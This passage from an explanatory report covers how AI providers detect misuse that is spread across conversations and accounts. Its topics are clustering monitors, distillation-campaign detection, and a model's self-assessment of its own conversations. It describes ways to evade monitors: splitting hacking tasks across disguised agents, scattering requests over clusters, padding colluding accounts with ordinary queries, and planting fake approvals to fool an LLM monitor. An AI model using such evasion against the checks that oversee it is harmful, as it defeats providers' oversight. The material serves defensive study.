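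Anthropic also used the clusters to find mistakes in its other monitors. It compared how often its classifiers flagged conversations in each cluster with a separate model's ratings of how worrying those conversations were. The classifiers had wrongly flagged job application advice and combat statistics for Dungeons & Dragons characters, and had often missed sexually explicit material when users asked for a translation of it.

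Clio works on conversations that have already finished, and staff examine a suspicious cluster before Anthropic acts against any account. Tamkin and colleagues say Clio is no use for rare cases, such as a single example of extreme misuse. The operations it found were large and repetitive. An attacker who requested a program in thirty different pieces would leave a much fainter pattern, and would have all thirty answers before an analyst saw it.

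### Grouping requests while they wait for an answer

The monitor that Brown and colleagues published in May 2026 does the grouping live, so that it can refuse a request before the model answers. It processes each request as follows:

1. A standard monitor reads the request and the conversation so far, and gives them a suspicion score, s, from 0 to 1.
2. An embedding model turns the same text into a list of numbers, e.
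3. The system multiplies e, number by number, with the centre of every existing cluster, c(1) to c(M), and adds up the products. The cluster with the highest total, e · c(j), is the best match.
4. If that total is below a routing threshold, τ, the request starts a new cluster. Otherwise it joins the best match, and the centre of that cluster shifts slightly towards it.
5. The cluster stores the request with its score, discards duplicates and sorts what remains from most to least suspicious.
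6. The system checks whether the request needs a closer look. It does if its own score is high, though not high enough for an outright refusal. It also does if the k highest scores in the cluster add up to more than a set amount and enough of the stored items are suspicious in their own right.
7. In either case, a language model reads the request alongside the most suspicious items from the cluster, whichever accounts they came from, and allows or refuses the request.

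The system also merges clusters that keep attracting the same traffic.

The sixth step allows several moderate scores to do what one high score would. Suppose that a score of 0.8 triggers a closer look by itself. A cluster triggers one when its four highest scores add up to more than 1.8 and at least four stored items score 0.3 or more. Six accounts send requests that land in the same cluster:

| Request | Score | Stored items scoring 0.3 or more | Sum of the four highest scores | Closer look? |
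|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.40 | No |
| 2 | 0.50 | 2 | 0.90 | No |
| 3 | 0.10 | 2 | 1.00 | No |
| 4 | 0.45 | 3 | 1.45 | No |
| 5 | 0.35 | 4 | 1.70 | No |
| 6 | 0.55 | 5 | 1.90 | Yes |

None of the six comes near 0.8, so a monitor that scored each one alone would pass them all. These numbers are invented. Brown and colleagues tuned the real thresholds on separate data.

Adding up only the highest scores helps keep a popular topic from triggering a review just because it has many requests. A thousand requests that each score 0.05 would add up to 50, but the top four add up to only 0.2. A very large cluster can still trigger a review, because it will contain a few high scores by chance. If one harmless request in a thousand scores 0.5, a cluster of 10,000 harmless requests will contain about ten with that score, and four are enough to pass the threshold. The language model in the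 last step then has to clear requests on that topic repeatedly.

### What the grouping costs

Clio's approach of sorting everything afresh would be far too slow for live traffic. With N earlier transcripts and embeddings of length d, the work grows in proportion to d × N². Comparing each new request with every earlier transcript would take work proportional to d × N. The online monitor compares it only with the M cluster centres:

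cost per request = O(1) + O(dM + M log M) + q × C

O(1) is the fixed amount of computation the standard monitor uses. The middle term covers comparing the request with the cluster centres and sorting the results. C is the computation the language model needs to read across accounts, and q is 1 if the request gets that closer look and 0 if not. For a provider with 100,000 stored transcripts in 2,000 clusters, checking a request against the centres takes 2,000 comparisons. Checking it against every transcript would take 100,000, and sorting all the transcripts into clusters again would take around ten billion.

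Since q is nearly always 0, about 99% of requests in the tests took little longer than with the standard monitor alone. The other 1% or so had to wait for the language model. A chat user would hardly notice one such delay, but an agent that sends hundreds of requests in a session will probably run into several.

### An attack built to be hard to find

To test the monitor, Brown and colleagues built an attack that was split across agents. A supervising model receives a hacking task, divides it up and gives each part to a different agent, presented as ordinary engineering work. The agents start with no knowledge of the whole task, and the supervisor combines their results. Attackers had already used a similar method in the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025.

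The supervisor, the open model gpt-oss-120b, solved none of ten difficult practice tasks on its own. With up to ten GPT-5.2 agents working on disguised parts of the tasks, it solved 37%. A standard monitor detected this attack a fifth as often as an earlier attack that split the work within one conversation, and the new attack typically completed at least twice as many actions before the monitor detected it.

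Splitting a task does not always help the attacker. When the supervisor could use up to 20 agents, its success rate fell to 20%, perhaps because the parts became too small to be useful. Splitting also helps little if the attacker already has a strong model. GLM-5, a more capable supervisor, solved 90% of the tasks both alone and with disguised helpers.

### How much the shared memory added

The researchers hid these attacks in harmless traffic from coding agents and web tasks, with either ten or a hundred harmless conversations for each harmful one. Both the standard and stateful monitors used GPT-4.1 mini.

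| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations with a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Stateful | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |

The range for the stateful monitor comes from several threshold settings. The lower detection rates at a hundred to one are partly due to stricter settings. When the researchers allowed refusals in 4.30% of harmless conversations, the stateful monitor caught 85.0% of attacks at that ratio too. The standard monitor needed refusals in 9.01% of harmless conversations to catch as many.

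The stateful monitor was also faster. At a ratio of a hundred to one, its time to detection was 25.4 harmful steps, compared with 37.2 for a standard monitor that caught 68.3% of attacks. This measure counts an undetected attack at its full length, so some of the improvement comes from missing fewer attacks. The rest comes from catching attacks earlier, which matters more for preventing damage because the later steps of a hacking attack usually do the most harm.

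An attack counted as caught if the monitor refused any one of its requests, but one refusal may not stop an attack. The supervisor could rephrase the request, send it from another account or do without that piece. The detection rates therefore measure how often the provider would get a first sign of an attack, and it may prevent fewer attacks than that.

The choice of harmless traffic probably also made the monitor's task easier. The "attacks" were practice exercises of the kind security students solve, and the monitor had to distinguish them mainly from ordinary programming and web tasks. Real traffic also includes professional security testing, which looks much more like an attack.

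### Two months of red-teaming

Six people then spent two months trying to get past successive versions of the monitor. They made more than 100,000 attacks in 2,985 sessions under 1,159 user IDs. They could see the suspicion scores and each request's cluster, which a real attacker could not, and they could wipe the monitor's memory and start again.

They found two main weaknesses. An attacker could change file names and vocabulary to scatter related requests over neighbouring clusters, so that no cluster collected enough evidence for a closer look. Brown and colleagues responded by matching each request to a set of related clusters instead of a single one. Ambiguous requests also stayed in the memory too long and caused false alarms, so the monitor now removes duplicates, ranks what it has stored and passes only the most suspicious items to the language model.

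Some of the red-teamers attacked the monitor, the language model that reads across accounts. They planted fake approvals and fake classifier results in their own requests, knowing that the monitor might later read them as evidence. The monitor caught this in 528 of 644 sessions (82%) and missed it in the other 116, even though its instructions were to treat everything in the transcripts as untrusted. Azarafrooz had warned of the same weakness in monitors that read a full log.

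In red-teaming, the monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, which its designers had not expected. People looking for a jailbreak try many variations, often under new user IDs, and these variations fall into the same clusters. The monitor flagged harmful requests more often as related material built up in other sessions. Within a single conversation, the flagging rate rose at first but levelled off after about 8,000 tokens. An attacker can escape a per-account history by opening a new account after each failure, but this does not evade the monitor as long as each attempt resembles the last.

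If the monitor shares memory between accounts, it may refuse an innocent user's request because of what strangers have written. Someone who asks an ordinary question about a web server during an attack on the same software may be placed in the attacker's cluster, where the language model is instructed to treat matching evidence from several sessions as a strong sign of misuse. A user refused for this reason could not find out why, because the explanation would be in other people's conversations.

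### How far real traffic lies from the tests

Nobody outside the providers knows what share of real traffic is harmful, but it is almost certainly far below one in a hundred. In the running example, 100 of the provider's million daily sessions are harmful, about a hundredth of the share in the harder of the two tests. If the false-positive rate stayed at 1.47%, the provider would refuse something in about 14,700 harmless sessions a day. That rate is roughly thirty times the refusal rate of Anthropic's probe-based system in its trial.

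Detection would probably get worse too. Brown and colleagues report that the stateful monitor's advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows very large. The extra traffic adds harmless requests to every cluster, and some will by chance score high enough to displace the attack's fragments from the evidence the language model reads.

A provider could lower the ratio of harmless to harmful sessions by running the monitor only on some of its traffic, such as conversations about computer security. If 2% of the million sessions were about security and included all 100 harmful ones, there would be about 200 harmless monitored sessions for each harmful one, which is much closer to the ratio in the tests. But the supervisor in this attack presents every part as ordinary engineering so that it does not look like security work. To include those parts, the filter would have to send most programming sessions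 to the monitor, and programming is among the most common uses of these models.

The monitor might still be useful at realistic ratios as an early stage of a cascade, where it would add evidence that no single-session check could supply. But the model might answer some of the attacker's requests while the second check was running.

Clustering works only if the fragments reach the same provider and resemble one another enough to share a cluster. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences, including one adapted from this clustering design, against attackers whose accounts the provider could not link. Every defence either failed to stop the attacks or blocked too many harmless requests.

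## When does a group of bad actors look just like ordinary users?

In October 2026, Khilar asked what a provider can still learn about a campaign when no records link its accounts and the only evidence is their queries. The answer depends heavily on how ordinary users behave, because they also act in groups.

Khilar studied only distillation, the copying of a model through its answers. This usually takes thousands of queries over several weeks, which gives a monitor a lot of data. The mathematical limits in the study also apply to other groups of accounts, including the thirty that each request one piece of a harmful program. But the detection rates are specific to distillation, and they probably overstate how well a monitor could detect a campaign that needs only thirty requests and finishes in an afternoon.

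### The benign-coordination barrier

A monitor that looks for the most coordinated group of accounts each week will always find one. Before a homework deadline, hundreds of students ask about the same problems. A company's scripts may send nearly identical prompts from several accounts. Khilar calls this benign coordination. It hinders detection because the monitor can spot a campaign only if no innocent group looks more distinctive that week.

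Suppose a monitor scores every group for distinctiveness, and the provider accepts a false alarm in one week out of a hundred. The threshold then has to be high enough that no group of ordinary users exceeds it in 99 weeks out of 100. If the top score among ordinary users is about 2 in most weeks but 4 in exam weeks, and exams take up a few weeks a year, the threshold has to be around 4. A campaign that scores 3 would go unnoticed all year, even in weeks when no other group scores above about 2.

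The barrier depends only on ordinary traffic, so a provider can measure it without any examples of attacks. The provider has to keep measuring because the barrier changes over time. Khilar compared the strongest shared pattern among ordinary accounts in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, with the pattern that remained after shuffling queries between accounts. The real pattern was 1.14 times as strong as the shuffled one in the first set of test weeks and 2.22 times as strong in the following months.

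A single group of innocent users can hide an attack. In a 100-account simulation of attacks on an image classifier, the monitor caught every campaign until Khilar added a tight cluster of ordinary users, after which it caught none. The innocent clusters scored 83 to 159 on the study's measure of concentration, while the attacks scored only 26 to 30.

### When the two groups behave identically

The hardest case is a campaign whose queries follow exactly the same pattern as those of some innocent group. If that group appears in a fraction π of ordinary weeks, and the monitor's false-alarm rate is α, then

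chance of detecting the campaign ≤ α / π

With a false-alarm rate of 1% and an innocent group that appears in 20% of weeks, the monitor can detect the campaign at most 5% of the time. In 1,000 weeks without a campaign, the innocent group appears in 200, and the monitor may raise a false alarm in only 10. Even if all 10 fall in those 200 weeks, the alarm goes off in 5% of them. A week with the campaign looks exactly like one of the 200, so the alarm goes off at the same rate.

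A better model could not exceed this limit, because the queries contain nothing that separates the two groups. The provider would have to accept more false alarms or find another kind of evidence. The limit is much looser if the innocent group is rare. If that group appears in only 2% of weeks, the same calculation gives a maximum detection rate of 50%.

An exact match with ordinary users is a strong assumption, and an attacker who writes the queries may not achieve it. Resellers that pass on real customers' requests might come close, but Khilar did not simulate them.

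### Small differences add up over weeks

If the campaign differs even slightly from ordinary traffic, the provider can accumulate evidence. Khilar uses a standard result from sequential testing, in which a tester adds each new observation to the evidence so far and stops once there is enough:

weeks to detection ≈ ln(1/α) / D

D measures how much evidence an average week provides. It is the average logarithm of how many times more likely the week's score is with a campaign than without one. For a false-alarm rate (α) of 1%, ln(1/α) is about 4.6, so detection takes about nine weeks if D is 0.5. Each week multiplies the odds in favour of a campaign by about 1.65, which comes to a factor of about 100 over the nine weeks.

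An attacker who imitates ordinary users well enough to halve D therefore doubles the wait to about 18 weeks but does not escape detection. This assumes that the campaign continues, the weeks are independent, and the provider knows how scores behave with and without a campaign. Nine weeks may be soon enough to be useful against copying, which goes on for months, but it is far too late for a hacking campaign that is over in a weekend.

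Monitoring for more weeks also makes a false alarm more likely. When set to raise an alarm in the first week that crossed its 1% threshold, Khilar's monitor raised at least one false alarm in about a quarter of 16-week periods without a campaign. Khilar also tested a conformal test martingale, a stricter method that keeps a running total of the evidence and limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 1%. This method is slower because a single week can add only a limited amount of evidence, so even an obvious campaign took about three weeks to detect.

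### How many useful queries can hide

Khilar also worked out which campaign would be hardest to detect. The attacker would send real users' prompts, choosing useful ones slightly more often than users do. If a share p of ordinary queries is useful to the attacker, then over n queries the attacker can add only about this many extra useful ones before an ideal monitor notices:

hidden extra queries ≈ √(2 × p × (1 − p) × n × ln(1/α))

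In the study, the useful queries were about mathematics, which made up 1.48% of ordinary traffic. The campaign sent 1,640 queries a week, or 19,680 over twelve weeks. Ordinary users sending 19,680 queries would ask about 291 mathematics questions, and the formula allows the campaign about 51 more.

The square root comes from random variation. A count that averages 291 typically varies by about 17 in either direction, and 51 is three times that. Because this variation grows with the square root of the number of queries, an attacker who sends four times as many queries can hide only twice as many extra useful ones.

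This limit assumes an ideal monitor that already has a list of the accounts to watch and the topic that matters. A real monitor has neither, so a real attacker can hide more. Khilar also calculated a limit for a monitor that can identify the accounts that mostly ask about mathematics but not the colluders among them. Among 100,000 accounts, about 14 colluders could pose as mathematics users for twelve weeks without detection. The number is small because only about 250 of the 100,000 would be genuine mathematics users. If a tenth of all accounts were of the relevant type, the same formula would allow about 92 colluders.

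Fifty-one extra queries would do little for someone copying a model, who needs thousands of training examples, but would be more than enough for someone who wants thirty pieces of a program.

### Finding accounts that move together

Khilar's monitor turns each query into an embedding and summarises an account's queries as a topic fingerprint. It then compares the fingerprint with ordinary traffic from the previous four weeks to produce a vector, y, that describes how the account's topics differ from normal. The length of y shows how unusual the account is, and its direction shows which topics the account leans towards.

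An early version of the monitor picked out suspicious accounts by both the length and direction of their arrows, but using length caused two problems. Someone who asks only about chemistry homework has a very long arrow and can dominate the results without colluding with anyone. An attacker can also shorten every colluder's arrow by mixing in ordinary requests. Doing so hardly changes the direction, since the arrows of fifty accounts that spend half their queries on mathematics all still point towards mathematics.

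The improved version therefore discards length. For any two different accounts a and b, it calculates

R(a, b) = y(a) · y(b) / (|y(a)| × |y(b)|)

R is 1 if the two accounts lean in exactly the same direction, 0 if their directions are unrelated, and negative if they lean in opposite directions. The monitor first subtracts the week's average from every account, so that a news story everyone asks about does not make all the accounts look alike. It also sets each account's comparison with itself to zero, so that a very topical user does not stand out alone. Khilar calls this step "hollowing" because it empties the diagonal of the comparison table.

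The monitor then finds the strongest shared direction in the table and treats the accounts that contribute most to it as the suspect group. It scores the group by how tightly its queries cluster around a broad topic, relative to how many of them are near-duplicates. It raises an alarm if the score is higher than the scores of 99% of past samples of ordinary traffic.

The comparison has to use whole past weeks, because the common statistical shortcut of shuffling accounts to create artificial "normal" weeks removes the benign coordination the monitor has to tolerate. Thresholds also go out of date. When Khilar set them once on early weeks, the monitor raised false alarms in 12% of later weeks instead of the intended 1%.

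*An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) uses a simpler method, comparing all the queries in a stretch of traffic with past ordinary queries without looking for a group. In Khilar's development tests, it caught 60% of the campaigns that sent mathematics questions but raised false alarms 11.6% of the time. Monitors that assessed each account separately caught at most 1%.

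### The test on 17 unseen weeks

Khilar made all the design choices using conversations from before May 2024, then ran the finished monitor once on the next 17 weeks of conversations. Khilar treated each internet address in the log as an account. Each sample contained 64 to 252 accounts, including 50 colluders in the campaign tests. A detection counted only if the monitor raised an alarm with the campaign present and stayed silent on the same sample without it.

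The table compares the early version with two versions that use only direction. One of these examines a single suspect group, and the other examines up to 20 and keeps the highest score.

| Traffic tested | Length and direction | Direction only, one group | Direction only, up to 20 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain campaign of mathematics questions | 86% | 100% | 97% |
| Same campaign, half padding | 0% | 57% | 0% |
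| Campaign built to be hardest to detect | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Honest team testing the model from ten accounts | 87% | 100% | 97% |
| Honest team testing the model from three accounts | 88% | 34% | 93% |
| Ordinary users only | 1.8% | 1.9% | 1.9% |

The version that examines one group by direction was clearly the best against padding. It caught 50% to 57% of padded campaigns across three versions of the attack, 89% with a different embedding model, and 96% when it monitored nearly the whole week's accounts together. It caught fewer when it examined more groups, because each additional innocent group is another chance for a high score. The threshold therefore has to rise, and the padded campaigns no longer exceeded it.

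The campaign built to be hardest to detect usually scored higher than ordinary traffic under the best version of the detector (AUC 0.97), but rarely above the threshold. Adding up scores over several weeks might therefore catch it. However, random collections of real users' prompts also scored unusually high. Khilar built the colluding accounts by mixing many people's prompts, so part of the signal may come from the mixing itself.

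### What hiding costs the attacker

Khilar also measured how much a copier could still gain while hiding. He trained a small model, with 360 million parameters, on the questions and answers that each campaign would have collected, then tested it on 400 school mathematics problems. Training on 3,000 openly collected examples raised the model's score by 10.4 percentage points. The campaign built to be hardest to detect raised it by only 2.2 points. The most successful hidden campaign, which used a language model to rewrite useful questions in the style of real users, raised it by 4.4 points, 42% of the open campaign's gain.

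That suggests an attacker gives up a lot by hiding, but the evidence is thin. It comes from one small model and one test, with two training runs, and 4.4 points is only about 18 problems. Khilar took the answers from existing datasets and logs, so the small model never learned from a live commercial model. The result also changed with a different model that already had some of the skill. That model improved by 9.8 points after just 100 examples, and padding did not reduce the gain. An attacker who needs only a few answers may lose almost nothing by hiding.

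A provider can also try to make extra accounts less useful without finding out who owns them. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) does this by linking the randomness in answers to similar questions across accounts. Each account's answers follow the same distribution as before, but someone copying the model by combining answers from many accounts learns less from each additional one. This would do little against someone assembling a harmful program, who needs each piece only once.

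### Where the monitor fails

The monitor failed most seriously when a campaign grew slowly. Its baseline for normal traffic comes from past weeks, so a campaign that grows gradually over eight weeks becomes part of that baseline. Detection fell from 98% to 32% for the best version and from 89% to zero for the version that examines up to 20 groups. A longer history does not solve the problem, because the threshold depends on the highest 1% of past scores, and the campaign can start to determine it once it is present in more than 1% of the samples.

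Keeping an old, uncontaminated record for comparison helps somewhat. In an earlier test, it raised detection of a slowly growing campaign from 12% to 44%, but it also raised the false-alarm rate to 5.2%, because ordinary users' interests change and a monitor with a frozen record flags those changes as suspicious.

Honest evaluation teams are a different problem, because the monitor is working as designed when it flags them. A customer who runs a standard mathematics test from ten accounts sends much the same queries as someone copying the model. Khilar expected the monitor to recognise the machine-generated questions typical of training datasets, but it caught 94% of campaigns that used human-written questions and 79% of those that used machine-generated ones. It detects groups that concentrate on a topic unusual in ordinary traffic. Tests covering many subjects triggered it only 2% to 7%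 of the time.

The biggest obstacle to using the monitor in practice is that colluders can be a very small share of accounts. They made up 14% to 50% of the accounts in Khilar's main tests. When they made up 2.5% or less, no detector had both a usable false-alarm rate and a good chance of catching the campaign. Fifty colluders among 100,000 accounts would be only 0.05%.

The monitor failed in larger populations because it selected the wrong accounts to score, not because the evidence had disappeared. When Khilar gave the early version's scoring step the true list of colluders, their score exceeded the threshold at every population size tested, up to 10,000 accounts. Examining up to 20 groups found 93% to 100% of unpadded campaigns, but only with thresholds chosen using the test data. With thresholds set in advance, as a provider would have to set them, the false alarm rate rose to at least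 5%.

Splitting the traffic into smaller batches did not help either. Each batch then contained only one colluder, with no partner to compare it to, and every detector failed in all 352 tests.

### Knowing that a group exists without knowing its members

Detecting that a campaign exists can require much less evidence than identifying the accounts in it. Statisticians have studied this difference using a method called higher criticism. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, introduce it with a story from the statistician John Tukey. A young psychologist runs 250 tests and is proud that 11 are significant at the 5% level. A senior colleague points out that chance alone would produce 12.5 on average.

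Tukey's remedy was to test the whole set of results at once:

HC = √n × (share significant at 5% − 0.05) / √(0.05 × 0.95)

Here n is the number of tests. The psychologist's results give −0.43. A value of 2 or more would suggest that some of the effects are real, but not which ones. Donoho and Jin repeat the calculation at many significance levels and keep the highest value, because nobody knows beforehand which level will give the strongest evidence.

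Donoho and Jin (2015), in *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects*, simulated a million measurements. In some runs, they shifted a thousand of them upward by two standard deviations, and higher criticism clearly distinguished these runs from runs with no shift.

Suppose the measurements are suspicion scores for a million accounts, and the thousand shifted scores belong to colluders. About 1,350 accounts would score more than three standard deviations above average by chance, and the colluders would raise that number to about 1,507. The increase of 157 is more than four times the usual random variation of about 37, so the provider has good evidence that something is wrong. But banning every account above that threshold would remove only 159 of the 1,000 colluders, along with about 1,350 innocent users.

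Higher criticism caught at most 1% of Khilar's campaigns while raising false alarms 7.5% of the time. It tests for accounts that are each slightly unusual, but these colluders were individually hard to distinguish from ordinary users. Its basic form also assumes that the measurements are independent, which is untrue of accounts that follow the same trends.

Khilar's monitor was better at detecting campaigns than at identifying their members. When the early version raised an alarm, 94% to 100% of the accounts it flagged were colluders, but it flagged only 12% to 31% of the group, or about 6 to 15 accounts out of 50. The versions that use only direction flagged about half of the colluders in the later test. An attacker could also steer the early version towards a few expendable accounts, so that banning every flagged account left 45 of the 50 active.

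A short list can still be a useful start to an investigation. When Khilar assumed that payment or network records had already identified 30% of a campaign, adding the accounts whose queries leaned in the most similar direction recovered 96% to 100% of the whole group. The result held in populations of up to 10,000 accounts, but the calculation used thresholds set on the test data and assumed that the provider knew the campaign's size. Even so, it suggests that a few connections between accounts can make the queries much more informative.

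### Is there an equivalent of the payee?

Companies that fight payment fraud also face large numbers of cheap accounts that look normal. Their advantage is that the stolen money has to reach a recipient. He and Loh (2026) describe how the ride-hailing company Grab uses this in *Combating Organized Platform Abuse*, and argue that organised fraudsters can't simultaneously operate on a large scale, keep costs low and spread their takings over many recipients. Opening another passenger account costs little, but each additional recipient may need a bank account and an identity check.

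In one case, fraudsters registered thousands of passenger accounts and used discount codes to pay for fake trips with drivers who were in on the scheme. Using a discount code is a very weak sign of fraud, and only about 16% of the passengers who used one on the day He and Loh examined were confirmed fraudsters. He and Loh therefore counted the codes by driver and calculated how far each driver's share was from the average:

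z = (driver's share − overall share) / √(overall share × (1 − overall share) / number of trips)

Suppose passengers use codes on 10% of all trips. A driver with codes on 12 of 100 trips has a z of about 0.7, which is unremarkable, while one with codes on 60 of 100 has a z of about 17. (The real system first moves the shares of drivers with few trips closer to the average, so that two unlucky trips do not make a driver look guilty.)

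Flagging only the passengers of drivers with a z score of at least 10 raised precision from 16% to 91% and still caught more than 99% of the known fraudsters. Reviewers could start with 84 drivers instead of more than 20,000 passengers. In a second case, benign coordination among ordinary customers produced z scores of up to about 30 during quiet periods, so He and Loh recommend a threshold of 40. In the discount case, that threshold raised precision to almost 94% but cut the share of fraudsters caught to about 90%.

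Review manipulators are easier to distinguish from ordinary users when they reuse accounts across attacks. Guo, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Principled Detection of Coordinated Manipulation from Aggregate Distortion and Account Reuse*, first check whether a product's ratings have shifted, without looking at who wrote them. They then count how often each account took part in suspicious periods. In tests that inserted artificial manipulation into real Amazon review histories, the AUC for identifying the manipulators rose from 0.50, no better than chance, to about 0.80 as the same accounts appeared in more of the attacks. The method cannot identify accounts that an attacker uses only once.

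AI misuse has no obvious payee that would link the accounts involved. Someone copying a model gets something valuable as soon as an answer arrives, and can combine the answers on a computer the provider never sees. The money goes to the provider, so the closest equivalent to a common payee is a payment card or reseller shared by many accounts. Khilar's study assumes the attacker has already hidden these connections, but some attackers fail to hide them. According to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Chinese AI Firms Used 16 Million Claude Queries* (2026), Anthropic said that the account networks behind three copying campaigns had "no single points of failure". It still traced each campaign to a particular laboratory through internet addresses, request data and shared infrastructure.

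When agents act on the outside world, their target may be a better point of connection between accounts. If agents on thirty accounts all probe the same company's server, the provider could count suspicious actions by target, much as Grab counts discount codes by driver. This would miss the parts of an attack that never touch the target, such as writing the software. A popular website would also attract many harmless agents, so the provider would have to look for an unusually high share of suspicious actions, not just a large number.

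Another way to detect a campaign may be to look for the software that divides its requests among accounts. *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) looks for this software in the timing of requests, which can show patterns even when the text looks ordinary. But legitimate users also ask for tools that rotate between access keys to avoid usage limits, so timing alone does not prove misuse.

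Khilar proposes testing for this kind of software by slowing down a suspected group at random times and checking whether its work moves to other accounts. The random timing means an attacker cannot prepare for the slowdowns by gradually changing what normal traffic looks like. Some real campaigns switch routes automatically when a provider blocks them, according to NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026).

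In simulations, the test detected every campaign that moved its work to accounts outside the suspected group. It also gave a false alarm in 82% to 98% of runs in which an honest team's software switched accounts for reliability. The full test took twelve weeks. At the precision Khilar measured in larger populations, it would slow down about 16 to 42 legitimate accounts for each campaign detected.

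## What do reviews after the response catch?

Khilar's twelve-week test can't run while a user waits for an answer, so it belongs in offline review, after the answers have gone out. With no deadline, a reviewer can spend an hour on one account, read a session to its end, compare the account with others, or wait a month to see whether the text appears on a news site. The provider can also recheck old traffic with a better model. The Next Web reports that in Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts, one case from January came to light only in August. Seven months is a long delay, but a filter that checks each answer only once can't catch what it missed the first time.

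However broad a search is, it has to leave few enough cases for people to read. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes one such search. Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 check everything people had typed while the filters were off, and the model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts, and found no clear misuse.

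The model did most of the filtering, but the last step, from 1,197 transcripts to 62, depended on knowing who had written them. A provider reviewing public traffic has no such list of authorised attackers, so its staff have to read transcripts from security students and crime novelists along with everyone else's.

### Asking the model that held the conversation

The usual way to review a conversation is to have another model read it from the beginning. Since June 2026, Anthropic has also asked the model that took part in the conversation to assess it. The company calls this self-assessment and described it publicly in October.

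The Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo reports in *অনৈতিক আচরণ শনাক্ত হলে গোপনে কথোপকথন পর্যালোচনা করবে ক্লড* that after each answer, Claude receives a hidden instruction to review the whole conversation, including what it has just written. Claude then writes a short verdict that users never see. According to Business Today, the verdict can include the reason for a flag, the category of harm, its priority and whether Claude refused the request. The system covers a large part of Claude's traffic, on every model released since Fable 5. It only flags, and the real-time safeguards still handle blocking.

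Self-assessment takes little compute because a language model can reuse its earlier work on a text up to the first change. The question comes at the end of the conversation, so Claude only has to read the question and write the verdict. A separate classifier would have to read the whole conversation, which might be 20,000 tokens, to reach a verdict of the same length.

Prothom Alo reports that self-assessment adds ten tokens per check and takes less than 2% of total computing, compared with about 24% for Anthropic's earlier safeguards and up to 16% for OpenAI's. The comparison with Anthropic slightly favors self-assessment, because the 24% figure is for the 2025 classifiers, and Anthropic's probe-based cascade already used far less computing. Unlike self-assessment, both the classifiers and the cascade can also stop an answer.

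The verdicts matched 78% of a more expensive classifier's flags on Fable 5, and 94% of the high-priority ones, but they also wrongly flagged 1% of harmless conversations. For the example provider, that would mean about 10,000 false alarms a day. At two minutes each, reviewing them would take 42 people working eight-hour days. The priority rating is therefore nearly as useful as the flag, because staff can start with the conversations that Claude rated most urgent and leave the rest to another automated check.

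Anthropic also tested whether Claude would catch kinds of harm that were missing from its training for this task. Researchers removed some examples of fraud and cyberattacks from the training data, and Claude still detected 90% of such threats. This suggests that a provider doesn't have to foresee every kind of misuse to catch it. But Claude had presumably read a great deal about fraud and hacking in its general training. The test therefore shows that practice on some familiar harms carries over to other familiar harms, and is weaker evidence about harms that nobody has described yet. The 90% also can't be compared with the 78%, since the two come from different tests.

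In live use in August 2026, self-assessment found more than 100,000 incidents connected with child sexual abuse that traced back to a single customer, and Anthropic reported them to law enforcement. A customer can be a company with many users, so one person may not be responsible for all the incidents. Prothom Alo reports that the system can detect complex misuse that conventional safeguards miss, which is the main reason to run it alongside them.

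### Can a model that has been fooled judge itself?

If an attacker has persuaded Claude that a request is harmless, Claude may well write afterward that the conversation was harmless. The same model would be reading the same misleading text, and it could make the same mistake twice. Business Today reports that Anthropic acknowledges self-assessment may miss harmful activity, especially when users deliberately try to get around its safeguards.

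However, Claude may wrongly answer a request and still flag the answer in its verdict. When it writes the verdict, it can read the full answer, which did not exist when it decided whether to respond. Instructions for making a weapon are recognisable however innocent the request looked. Judging whether content is harmful is also different from deciding whether to answer, and in the BELLS tests Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes answered questions that it classified as harmful. Finally, an attacker sees at once whether Claude has answered but never sees the verdict, so it is hard to refine a jailbreak to evade the review.

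An attacker who knows about the hidden question can still prepare for it. Planted approvals got past Brown and colleagues' monitor in 18% of sessions, even though the monitor was a separate model told to distrust the transcripts. Claude, by contrast, has to judge a conversation in which it has already complied with the user.

The overall rate of 78% could hide a much lower rate for the requests that Claude answered, which matter most, because it can also include requests that Claude refused. As an invented example, suppose the expensive classifier flags 1,000 conversations, and Claude refused in 700 of them. Claude should have little trouble flagging a request for ransomware that it has just refused, so say it flags 98% of the 700, or 686. To reach 780 in total, it would need to flag only 94 of the 300 conversations in which it answered, or 31%. Since the verdict can record whether Claude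 refused, Anthropic could calculate the two rates separately.

Self-assessment would be a poor sole safeguard. It doesn't block any answers, and it probably shares more of its misses with refusal training than a separate classifier or probe would. It is much easier to justify as an addition to a classifier or probe, because it takes little extra compute.

### From a flag to a ban

The provider's staff normally read flagged conversations. When a business keeps its own data under Anthropic's enterprise scheme, its own security team reads them instead, as Abdullahi describes. If the reviewers find misuse, the provider can warn the user or suspend or close the account.

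Closing an account at once is not always wise. The operator learns from the ban which account attracted attention, and the rest of the campaign keeps running. In Khilar's calculation, knowing 30% of a campaign's accounts led to nearly all the others, so the provider may do better to look for connected accounts first and ban them together. The campaign continues while the provider waits, which may be tolerable for a few more days if the operation is collecting training data, but not if it is inside a hospital's network.

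Most bans can't get this kind of attention. Anthropic banned 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025, received 35,000 appeals and overturned about 1,000 bans. By the first half of 2026, bans had grown more than 16-fold, to 11.4 million, and reversals 42-fold. The share of appeals that succeeded rose from about 3% to about 11%. The company may have become more willing to admit mistakes, but it was also banning more than 60,000 accounts a day, and at that pace software has to make most of the decisions.

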